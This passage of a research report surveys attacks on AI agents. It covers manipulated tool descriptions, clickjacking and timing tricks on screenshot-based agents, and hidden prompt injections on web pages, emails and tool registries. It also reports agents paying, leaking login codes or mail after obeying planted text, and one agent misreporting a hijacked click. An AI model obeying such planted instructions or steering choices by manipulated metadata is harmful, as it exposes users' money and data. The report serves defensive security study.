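A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, did not help. The manipulated descriptions were on average slightly more predictable than human-written ones, and the two groups' perplexity scores overlapped almost completely. But the manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, and length and perplexity together separated the groups fairly well. Sneh and colleagues suggest a filter that uses both measures but did not build one.

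### Getting a harmful tool called

One successful call to a harmful tool is enough to do damage. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, simulated a tool that collects personal data. They built agents for ten kinds of work, such as managing investments or prescriptions, and gave each agent an invented user's profile with 11 personal details. The agent's standing instructions marked these details as confidential. The attacker's tool had an attractive name and description and listed the personal details among its inputs.

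In the paper's main result, agents called the harmful tool in 81% to 95% of cases when attackers knew what the agent does and which tools it has. The table compares these attackers with ones who lack this knowledge, and shows the effect of adding a warning to the agent's instructions to reject tools that look hostile or abnormal.

| Model | Attacker knows the tools | Same, with warning | Attacker does not know them | Same, with warning |
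|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 89.0% | 83.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 90.4% | 76.6% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 39.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 77.1% | 23.1% | 11.2% |

The warning did little against a well-informed attacker, but it halved the rate for GPT-4o mini when the attacker was uninformed. A second defence reworded the user's request to remove planted instructions. It made almost no difference, probably because the manipulation was in the tool list. According to the conference abstract of *Attractive Metadata Attack*, an auditor also failed to detect the attack. When the agent received the tools through MCP, the rates were 81% to 88% for informed attackers and 20% to 75% for uninformed ones.

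Mo and colleagues do not report how often agents called the same tool with an ordinary description, so their results do not show how much the attractive wording increased calls. The closest comparison is a tool whose attractive description came from a simpler prompt to a language model. Informed attackers got agents to call that tool in 72% to 90% of cases, so most of the attack's success did not depend on the paper's more elaborate method.

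Once an agent called the tool, it almost always handed over the data. With Gemma, for example, the call rate was 95.6% and the measure of leaked data was 94.7%. Telling the models to keep the details confidential offered little protection, although they were somewhat more careful with credit card numbers. Users had little reason to suspect anything, since agents targeted by informed attackers still completed between 86% and nearly 100% of their tasks.

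Shi, Yuan and colleagues made the attack harder by adding the search step. In their attack, ToolHijacker, they placed one malicious tool in a library of 199 tools and, separately, in one of 9,650. The attacker knew what kind of task to target but could not see the other tools, the users' requests, the search program or the model. The researchers chose seven tasks for each library, wrote 100 versions of each task's request, and tested eight models.

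Without the malicious tool, the models picked a correct one in 87% to 100% of cases. With it, they picked the malicious tool in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, the library and how the researchers had produced the malicious tool's description. Against GPT-4o, the more successful version of the attack worked in 96.4% of cases with the small library and 85.1% with the large one. Later conference slides by Shi, Yuan and colleagues give slightly higher figures of 96.7% and 88.2%. A smaller test with four different search programs gave similar results.

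The malicious tool reached the shortlist every time in the small library and at least 95% of the time in the large one. But when its description only matched the task, without text aimed at the model's final choice, the model picked it at most 5% of the time. Descriptions that consisted mainly of blunt commands bore little resemblance to any request, so the search program seldom retrieved them, and GPT-4o chose none of the five kinds tested more than about a third of the time. The search step therefore gives some protection against crude attacks but little against text that also describes the task well.

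Five defences failed to stop ToolHijacker. Two, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data, but the model still chose the malicious tool 87% to nearly 100% of the time. Shi, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the tool descriptions, which stay close to the task and contain no obvious foreign instruction. A third defence checked whether a description distracted a model from a simple test instruction, and missed every malicious tool. Two perplexity filters also missed most of them, detecting at best three out of seven.

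### Choosing a tool and obeying its description

Shi, Yuan and colleagues call their attack prompt injection, but it is also a manipulated menu, because its text is meant only to influence whether the agent chooses the attacker's tool. *MindGuard* (2025) covers a different attack, in which a tool description from one server makes the agent misuse a legitimate tool from another. The agent may call a tool unrelated to the request, or call the right tool with altered inputs. For example, a description elsewhere in the list might change the delivery address the agent gives to a florist's tool.

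The attack in *MindGuard* works even if the malicious tool never runs. The paper excludes cases where the tool does run, on the grounds that ordinary permission systems would readily detect them. This seems too optimistic for the tool that Mo and colleagues simulated. A permission system can block a weather tool that deletes files, but a booking tool can legitimately request a name and address, and the system may be unable to track where those details go afterwards.

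In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack on running software. They collected 304 working tools from a public platform, made 405 hostile versions by altering the names, descriptions, inputs or outputs, and combined them with 65 user tasks into 2,000 attack cases. Across ten models and 12 types of attack, attacks succeeded in 40.35% of cases on average. This average includes attacks through inputs and tool outputs, so it does not measure how easily a misleading list alone steers an agent.

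Unrelated instructions hidden in descriptions succeeded in 20.2% of cases. The rate was 0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 48.9% for GPT-5 and 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The researchers tested attacks on selection only in combination with a second attack, because choosing a copy of a good tool does no harm by itself. The table shows these combinations, and its last column gives the second attack's success rate when the agent had no honest tool to choose.

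| How the hostile tool attracted the agent | What it did next | Combined success | Second attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name similar to the honest tool's | Returned a false error message with instructions | 14.6% | 39.2% |
| Unsupported praise | Returned a false error message with instructions | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| Unsupported praise | Returned a message posing as the user | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Unsupported praise | Required information it did not need | 42.5% | 76.5% |

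The attacks in the first two rows have the same second stage, so their rates suggest that praise attracted agents about twice as often as a similar name did. The combined rates understate how often agents chose the hostile tool, because some chose it but then resisted the second stage.

GPT-5's results differed sharply between the two steps. False error messages succeeded in only 1.3% of cases, and messages posing as the user in 0.3%. But when a praised tool required unnecessary information, the attack succeeded in 86.3% of cases. The attack depended on GPT-5 calling the hostile tool, so the model must have chosen that tool over an honest alternative at least 86.3% of the time. Its greater resistance to planted instructions did not extend to publishers' praise for their own tools.

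GPT-4o mini had the opposite result. The unnecessary-input attack succeeded in 95% of cases when the model had no alternative tool, but in only 5% when an honest tool was available. Unlike a false error message, an extra input is visible before the model chooses a tool. GPT-4o mini may have avoided the hostile tool for that reason, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this pattern, with the highest rates of both task completion and successful attacks. GPT-5 is an exception, as it completed 84.3% of user tasks under attack, the second-highest rate, but had a below-average attack success rate of 37.2%.

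The experiments also tested MCIP, a separate model that checks exchanges between the agent and its tools for risky behaviour. It lowered the average success rate of attacks from 40.4% to 28.7%, but task completion also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. With GPT-5, attack success fell by only 4 percentage points, while task completion fell by 14.

### How closely the tests match real use

Attackers don't always need to know about rival tools, though they can study the descriptions on public marketplaces. ToolTweak normally assumes that the publisher also receives usage statistics and a sample of users' requests. Without any knowledge of requests or rival tools, it reached a selection rate of around 60%, compared with around 80% with full knowledge. ToolHijacker also succeeded without either kind of knowledge. But the uninformed attackers in Mo and colleagues' tests did much worse against Qwen2.5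 and GPT-4o mini, so the value of this knowledge depends on the model and the task.

Open marketplaces offer many similar tools. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. This figure counts all the specifications publishers have posted, whether or not anyone uses them. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), most published servers cannot simply be launched and used. Researchers have found harmful tools in real registries. Signed tools and registry checks could make such tools harder to publish.

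For an individual user, the tools available to the agent at the same time matter most. If someone has installed only one flower-delivery tool, the agent has no alternative to pass over. The experiments usually offered at least one honest equivalent, and often four or five, but none measured how many equivalents people install. To estimate that about $248,000 a year in web search fees would be diverted, Wang and colleagues had to assume that 80% of users of a web search server would also install at least one competitor, and that 40% would install five.

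Products also differ in how much of the list they show the model. Wang and colleagues ran their tests in Cline, a popular program for using MCP servers, where the model chose directly among the installed servers. With OpenAI's tool search, the model does not see every tool's details at first. Such a search can keep irrelevant tools away from the model, but the publisher's text still influences the result. An agent that searches a whole marketplace for each task would be more exposed than one limited to a few tools its user picked, because an attacker would not have to persuade anyone to install a tool.

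The newest models in these experiments, including GPT-5, date from 2025. Later models may judge descriptions more critically, but a model cannot detect a false description by careful reading if it is as modest and plausible as a true one. Faghih and colleagues therefore propose giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, collected by a trusted third party or agreed among many agents.

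## Demonstrations that a click can land on something else

Clickjacking makes a click land on something other than what the clicker sees or intends. It is older than AI agents, and browsers have offered partial protection against it since 2009.

### Clickjacking and the rules against it

Web security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman planned to present clickjacking at a New York conference in September 2008 but withdrew the talk because Adobe wanted time to repair one of its products, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure of Major New Web 'Clickjacking' Threat Gets Deferred* (2008). Grossman told CGISecurity in an interview, *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), that he had recently heard browser makers had known about the attack since 2002. He believed advertising fraudsters might be using it but wasn't sure. On 7 October, another researcher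 published a demonstration that took control of a visitor's webcam, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe releases Flash Player workaround to defend against clickjacking attack* (2008).

Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII*, a blog post from January 2009, uses a shop with one-click purchases to explain the attack. A hostile page displays the real shop in a frame (an area that shows another web page) and covers the shop's picture of a laptop with a picture of a cat. A visitor who is logged in to the shop and clicks in the wrong place buys the laptop.

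The same post introduced a remedy in which a site sends an instruction with its pages, telling the browser never to display them in a frame or to do so only within the site itself. Chrome for Developers' *Mitigate clickjacking with XFO or CSP* describes a second rule with the same purpose in a site's wider security policy.

Both rules work only if the site's owner turns them on. Hansen doubted that Microsoft's version would do much good, according to Computerworld's *Researcher: IE8 clickjacking protection will have no impact*. Three years later, *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012) examined about 2 million web pages and found that about 15% of the sites protected themselves. Some owners cannot use the rules everywhere because they want other sites to frame their content, as Facebook does with its "Like" button.

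### An experiment on people

*Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) describes two conditions a click must meet to express a person's choice. The person must see both the real target and the real pointer, and must have enough time to take in what is there. A page breaks the visual condition by hiding the target or drawing a false pointer. It breaks the timing condition by swapping the target just before the click, since people need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change. By 2012, attackers had widely used hidden buttons to make people "like" or tweet links, but the researchers knew of no timing attack outside demonstrations.

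Researchers tested three simulated attacks on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned the 2,064 people in the analysis to 27 groups. A false pointer led 31 of 72 people (43%) to press a button that would have turned on their webcam. In a group shown no trick, 4 of 68 pressed it. A window that appeared in the middle of a double-click led 43 of 90 people (47%) to press a button that would have opened their Google account to the attacker. Many of the others escaped only because the window loaded too slowly.

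The third attack hid a "Like" button in a fast clicking game and succeeded with 83 of 84 people (98%). But that figure is weak evidence of clickjacking's effectiveness, because 83 of 84 people in another group also pressed the button when the game presented it as the next target.

The researchers' defence, InContext, has sites mark their sensitive buttons. When someone clicks a marked button, the browser compares the screen with a picture of how the button should look on its own, and cancels the click if the two differ. The check took at most about 30 milliseconds. InContext also includes measures against false pointers and sudden changes, which the researchers simulated in their experiments. Freezing the screen around the button reduced the number of people tricked by the false pointer to 3 of 72. Requiring the pointer to leave the new window and come back stopped the double-click attack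 for all 88 people who had this protection.

In the game, the strongest defence made people wait one second after the pointer reached the button. Only 1 of 71 people then clicked it on their first approach, but 45 clicked it eventually. Huang and colleagues point out that such a defence can stop accidental clicks but not deliberate ones that people may later regret.

### Why agents are exposed differently

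An agent usually chooses where to click from a screenshot and doesn't look again until it has acted, whereas a person watches the screen until they click. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between the screenshot and the click for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten desktop tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23.

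A timing trick can take several seconds against an agent, whereas against a person it has to fit into a fraction of a second. The longer delay also weakens defences designed for people. A browser that ignores clicks on a new button for half a second gives a person time to notice the button, but an agent that took its screenshot six seconds earlier would still click where the old button was.

In other respects, agents may be harder to fool than people. An agent that sends coordinates does not use the pointer on the screen to aim, so a false pointer should matter less. Agents that read a page's structure can select an element by its identifier, so the click reaches that element even if it has moved. But the structure can also include elements that a person cannot see or reach, which is how Browser Use pressed a donation button behind several open windows in the TrickyArena tests.

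The framing rules protect an agent as well as a person if the agent's browser enforces them. But they only govern whether one site may appear inside another, so they don't stop a florist from moving the buttons on its own page or from swapping the links as in WebDecept.

### The Operator case study

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft team's test of OpenAI's Operator on a simulated blog. The user asked the agent to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. The page showed a single button, "Enter the blog", which lay over a hidden payment form from another site. Operator clicked the button and submitted the simulated payment in the user's logged-in session, without asking for confirmation. The other site received the click as if the user had made it.

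Jones and colleagues partly blame the delay between the screenshot and the click. But the hidden form they describe seems to have been in place from the start, so a faster agent would probably have made the same mistake. The attack resembles the hidden laptop purchase of 2009, and a framing rule on the payment site should have blocked it if Operator's browser enforced such rules.

The case study does not report the number of attempts or the success rate. As a proof of concept, it shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work or whether anyone is using it. The team also tried similar attacks on several of Microsoft's internal agents and reports consistently finding the same kinds of weakness, but the details are confidential.

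The result may not apply to current products either. Jones and colleagues reported the weakness to OpenAI and write that the Operator team has since introduced mitigations, which their disclosure notice does not describe. They recommend that agents check, at the moment of the click, whether a button does what its label suggests, and that users log in again before payments. The three other demonstrations date from early 2026, before Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and mention no vendor response.

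### Pages that change while the agent is planning

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the Forbes homepage, which loads an advertisement shortly after the rest of the page. The advertisement partly covers the place where a reader would click to continue, so an agent that took its screenshot before the advertisement loaded can click on it by accident. This can happen without an attack, but a hostile site could time such a change deliberately.

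The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. In five of the 14 cases, the layout changed. For example, Amazon's homepage rotated to a different promotion before the agent clicked. In seven cases, the content changed, such as when the price of a plane ticket rose from $500 to $700 while an agent with a $600 limit was deciding whether to buy it. In the other two, a login code or a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from programs) expired.

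Every agent failed all nine cases with changed content or an expired step. Seven also failed all five layout cases, while Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, which select elements by their identity in the page, passed all five. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks on coordinates, and it failed the layout cases like the agents that only see screenshots. For layout changes, how an agent clicks therefore seems to matter more than how it reads the page. Neither helps when the content changes, such as the price beside the correct button.

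These results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose pages that change and, on their own pages, set when the changes happened. Some of the failures are also mild, such as reporting a share price that had changed since the agent last looked, a mistake a person reading the price aloud could easily make.

### Checking again before the click

As a countermeasure, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the agent was planning. Just before the click, the software checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

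They added this check to OpenAI's sample computer-use agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the agent failed at least once in every case, and a warning in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no difference. With the check, it never failed. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

The check leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, in which the page can still change. Jiang and colleagues estimate the remaining risk with a simple model. If planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every length equally likely, and the gap lasts *w* seconds, then a single change to the page falls into the gap with a probability of at most

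*p* = *w* / (*b* − *a*)

provided that *w* is shorter than *b* − *a*. They put their agent's planning time at 10 to 15 seconds, so the limit is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded even less often. It worked twice in 1,000 attempts when the page always changed after the same delay, and three times in 1,000 when the delay varied at random.

The main drawback is likely to be unnecessary interruptions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop the agent. They counted wrong actions and measured delay, but did not measure how many tasks the agent still completes. On a page that updates its prices every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to plan might never click.

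Only the browser could completely close the gap between an agent looking at the page and clicking on it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit a click with a condition, such as the identity or position of the intended button. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and would otherwise prompt the agent to look again. Browsers do not currently offer this to outside agents.

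Checking the screen again just before the click also cannot catch a trick that was already there in the first screenshot. The florist's shipping box is ticked both in the screenshot and at the moment of the click, so the software would detect no change.

### Changes from elsewhere on the desktop

Xu's experiments assume a more powerful attacker, who can already run a program on the user's computer, for instance through a malicious application or browser extension. The program needs no administrator rights. But such an attacker could often harm the user without involving the agent, so Xu's results matter less for ordinary websites than those of Jiang and colleagues.

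The program changed the screen one second after the agent's screenshot. In some trials it covered the whole screen, and in others it raised a window over a shop's "Place Order" button. In a third group, it invisibly changed the shop's page so that the order went to the attacker's address. The table shows the attack's success rate over 45 trials for each combination.

| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
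|---|---|---|---|
| Whole screen covered | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Window over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Invisible change to the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Xu had placed the window where Claude usually clicked, and Qwen3.6-plus aimed slightly lower, so its zero in the second row does not mean that it was more careful. Two less intrusive overlays, a banner in the corner and a warning in the middle of the screen, never captured any of Claude's clicks, although the warning often stopped Claude from finishing the task. When the window or the invisible change captured a click, Claude reported that it had pressed "Place Order", so its report would not have alerted the user.

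Xu's countermeasure takes another screenshot just before the click. It compares the area around the target, then the rest of the screen, and finally the list of open windows, and cancels the click if it finds a suspicious difference. It stopped Claude's click in all 180 trials with a visible change and added less than 0.1 seconds. The invisible change still succeeded in 44 of 45 trials, and in the other trial unrelated movement on the screen triggered the cancellation.

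The check raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but that is too few trials to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, and the rate could be higher on busy web pages than on Xu's test desktop. The check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area have changed noticeably. The small banner in the corner changed 1.1%, so a rotating advertisement of a similar size would probably cause a click to be cancelled too.

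The two teams' checks miss different things. A monitor inside the browser cannot detect a window that another program opens over the browser, and comparing screenshots does not reveal a change that alters no pixels. Xu therefore proposes checking the page's code as well as comparing screenshots, but did not test a code check.

### Comparing the target with the agent's reasons

Agents also click on the wrong thing without an attacker's help. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of three causes of misdirected clicks, along with altered screenshots and changes to the screen after the screenshot is taken. In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The paper cites a test on professional software in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 2025 model, located the right element 43.6% of the time. Newer models may well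 do better, but even an occasional miss can do damage if the neighbouring button deletes something.

One demonstration uses altered screenshots of a simulated security dashboard. An attacker already controls the software that runs the agent, and that software shows the model a screenshot in which a routine "Acknowledge Alert" button and a restricted button for resetting passwords have swapped places. A click on what looks like the routine button then opens the reset dialog.

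In this demonstration, a script rather than a language model clicked where a deceived model would be expected to click. The demonstration therefore confirms where such a click would land, but does not measure how often models would fall for the picture. The attacker would also need control of the agent's software, and could presumably use it to send harmful clicks without deceiving the model. The deception would mainly make the harmful click look like an ordinary mistake in the records.

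Liu and colleagues propose a check that runs outside the agent before each click. One part examines the image around the intended click location, and the other examines the model's stated reason for clicking. Each compares what it finds with examples of permitted and forbidden actions, and either can block the click. The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

The researchers tested it on 260 real screenshots from 26 professional applications, pairing each screenshot with one correct click and three simulated mistakes. The best version blocked 87.4% of the mistakes, but also 11.2% of the correct clicks. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent that needed eight clicks to buy a bouquet would be wrongly blocked at least once in about 61% of purchases.

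The two parts catch different problems. In 20 scenarios with plain buttons such as "Send", the picture gave no warning of harmful actions, but the stated reasons separated all the harmful cases from the harmless ones. The reasons were less useful on the professional software, where they raised false alarms about many correct clicks.

The check also mostly looks for signs of danger in the intention and the target separately, rather than comparing the two. In another test, with 13 scenarios, it blocked all seven harmful clicks and two of the six safe ones. The researchers judged only one of the seven to be a real mismatch, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but was about to press "Install Now". The check blocked the other six because the buttons themselves looked dangerous. A "Place order" button that a user has asked the agent to press would be hard to judge this way, because it looks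 the same whether the total is right or wrong.

Someone also has to collect examples of harmful and harmless instructions for each workplace or application. When the examples came from a different setting, the text comparison flagged every harmless instruction as harmful. The check cannot assess what an agent types into a form, and because it assesses each click separately, it cannot detect a series of harmless-looking clicks that do damage together.

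## Case reports from products, live websites and tool registries

Most of the agents in the experiments so far worked in simulated shops or on test desktops. Researchers also stage attacks on products that people already use, which can show that a product is vulnerable but involve no victims. Security teams have found traps that attackers planted on live websites and in tool registries. These traps are evidence that someone is trying to exploit agents, but it is rarely clear whether anyone has succeeded.

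Many of these reports treat misleading options and planted commands as one problem, although the two need different remedies.

### Fake shops and phishing pages

In August 2025 the security firm Guardio tested Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in agent that can click, fill in forms and buy things. For the test, described in *Scamlexity*, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart store, opened it in Comet and asked the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs the agent put the watch in the cart, filled in the saved address and card number, and completed the purchase without asking the user. In others it refused because the site looked suspicious, or left the checkout to the user. Guardio does not report how many runs ended each way.

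The fake shop is nearly a pure example of a manipulated menu, because the page gave the agent no commands and only misrepresented who was behind it. The user had already opened the fake shop, so the agent never had to choose between it and the real one. The agent's only safe choice was to stop, as with the inflated total in the WebDecept tests.

Guardio also sent an email that claimed to be from an investment manager at Wells Fargo but came from a newly created address with no connection to the bank. The email linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. A person who handles such an email alone may notice the odd sender or web address, but this user saw only a login page that their own browser had opened.

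A third test used a fake captcha, a check meant to tell people from programs. Hidden text claimed that this was a special captcha an agent could solve by pressing a button. Comet pressed it and downloaded a file, which was harmless in the test. Guardio calls this prompt injection, but also explains that the text was meant to mislead the model, not override its instructions. The hidden text concerned only its own button, much like a false label, so the case falls on the border between prompt injection and menu manipulation.

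Guardio's report does not mention a fix. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* reports that in a later Guardio test, Comet took under four minutes to fall for another phishing scam.

### Commands hidden in pages and messages

Most other staged attacks on AI browsers rely on planted commands. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated one on Comet in July 2025 and describe it in *Agentic Browser Security*. They work for Brave, a browser company that was then developing its own browsing agent. A Reddit comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it. When the user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. Anyone who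 saw the reply could have taken over the account.

Comet passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request, and the model treated the comment as part of the request. The agent did not compare any options in this case.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the problem was gone. After publishing its findings on 20 August, Brave discovered that Perplexity had still not fully fixed the problem and reported it again. In October Brave disclosed two more bugs in AI browsers, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that it was unclear from Brave's post whether the vendors had fixed either of them (Willison (2025)).

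Notebookcheck reports that the security firm Zenity staged similar attacks with emails and calendar invitations. The attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, required only one prepared email and a routine request to summarise the inbox. The attackers obtained the contents of the user's Gmail, gained access to the whole Google Drive and took over three other accounts. The attack worked even in a mode where the agent asks before it acts.

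According to Darinor's blog post *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a University of Washington team tested seven browsers with AI assistants in January and February 2026. The team studied the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, the researchers carried out a complete attack using a hostile page that displayed another site in a frame and contained a hidden instruction. When the user asked for a summary, the agent copied text from the framed site into a form, which sent it to the attacker.

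Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers did not carry it out in full on these three. The post's figure of four vulnerable browsers out of seven therefore combines one demonstrated attack with three possible ones. Firefox's AI Mode had the fewest capabilities of the seven and was the least exposed. The framing rules that protect sites against clickjacking should also stop this attack.

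The researchers gave all seven vendors at least 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, while Anthropic did not reply. OpenAI declined the report, saying it did not demonstrate a complete prompt injection. This is hard to reconcile with Darinor's account of the attack on Atlas. According to the post, the researchers see no clear way to solve the problem without giving up the capabilities that make these browsers attractive.

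Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. For one of these attacks, the security firm Manifold found that Claude for Chrome starts any of nine built-in tasks when it registers a click, without checking whether a person made it. Another browser extension can therefore fake the click and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rates the flaw as high in severity under default settings, and as critical if the user has let the agent act without asking. The attack works because the software accepts a forged click as the user's own, not because the agent picks a misleading option or obeys a planted command.

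### A government test of hijacking

Before most of these products existed, the US AI Safety Institute measured how often agents obey planted commands. Its tests, published in January 2025, used an agent that ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, files and a calendar. The agent received ordinary tasks, and some of the material it had to read contained an attacker's instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks for this model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

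A low score against known attacks may therefore mean only that nobody has tried hard enough. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September, it reported that agents running the Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running leading American models. Both evaluations tested prompt injection, not manipulated menus.

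### Live sites that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes a live website that posed as software documentation to target agents looking for help with a programming error. The page claimed that fixing the error required buying a $3 licence key, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The attacker had hidden some of this text from people while leaving it readable to agents. But the site also tried to cheat human programmers, who saw the same payment options. Zscaler traced ten similar sites to the same attacker through pages on GitHub.

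To test the trap, Zscaler built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models in a sealed environment. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The other 22 did not, even though the agent's standing instructions were to operate independently and decide which tools to use.

There is no good evidence that anyone lost money to this site. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but SC Media confirms that none matched the sum the site asked for. The payments were larger, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. Checking the address would not reveal card payments. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses.

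Zscaler also found a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Hidden text on the copy instructed AI models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the copy when they were also given the real site. When the real site was missing, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy if it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it if it was the only source. Zscaler had asked the models directly which addresses they could trust, so an agent carrying out a task might do worse.

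*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases of commands planted on live websites. Four tried to make an agent spend money by donating, paying for a subscription, buying running shoes or transferring $5,000. Many of the others look more like jokes or protests, such as a command to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all the planted text that Unit 42 detected, the most common aims were producing irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

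The moderation cases include a scam advertisement for "military glasses", whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real ad-checking system.

The running-shoe site used both methods. Its visible page, much like those in the DECEPTICON tests, offered a "limited" prototype shoe at a supposed 50% discount and described it as the best choice for serious athletes. The site also had hidden text telling agents to buy the shoe immediately. Its address is on Zscaler's list too, so adding the two reports' cases together counts this attacker twice.

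Google searched more systematically, using Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The genuine cases included pranks, requests to leave a site alone, businesses promoting themselves, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files.

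Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32%. Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media and sites that require a login. Most of the attacks were crude, and the researchers attribute many to individuals experimenting.

### Companies that plant recommendations

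Ordinary businesses also plant text for AI assistants, to win customers. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this instruction to its memory, it may later treat it as the user's own preference.

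Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons probably helped the practice spread. The search covered only links in emails and relied on typical words such as "remember", so it would have missed buttons that never appeared in an email and requests with unusual wording.

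The practice deceives a person first. The visitor faces a manipulated menu, because the button's label promises a summary but pressing it also sends the assistant a planted command. If the assistant obeys, the harm comes weeks later, when the user asks which florist to order from and the assistant favours one without saying why.

Microsoft does not report how many people pressed the buttons or how many assistants stored the instruction. Its example of a company that spends millions on a supplier because of a planted recommendation is invented. Success varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the reported effects in Copilot. Another AI-generated database entry, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), misreports the 50 requests as "over 50 companies".

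### An email tool that kept copies

In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, which delivers email for businesses, offers a server that lets agents send email. Someone copied the server's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of software packages. The package worked as expected until version 1.0.16, which added one line of code that secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside address.

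An agent that used this tool had no way to notice the copy, because the tool sent the email as expected and reported success. The tool's label was accurate but left out the copy, just as "Place order" leaves out the preselected shipping. The attack didn't use a planted command. A person had made the important choice earlier, when they installed the package because they thought it was Postmark's own.

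The scale of the harm is uncertain. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but calls this figure a guess. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, which can include repeat installations and automated copying.

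The dates also cast doubt on Koi's claim that teams had relied on the tool for months. According to The Hacker News, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version two days later. If so, two days was hardly long enough for the 15 earlier, harmless versions to build much trust, and the borrowed name probably mattered more.

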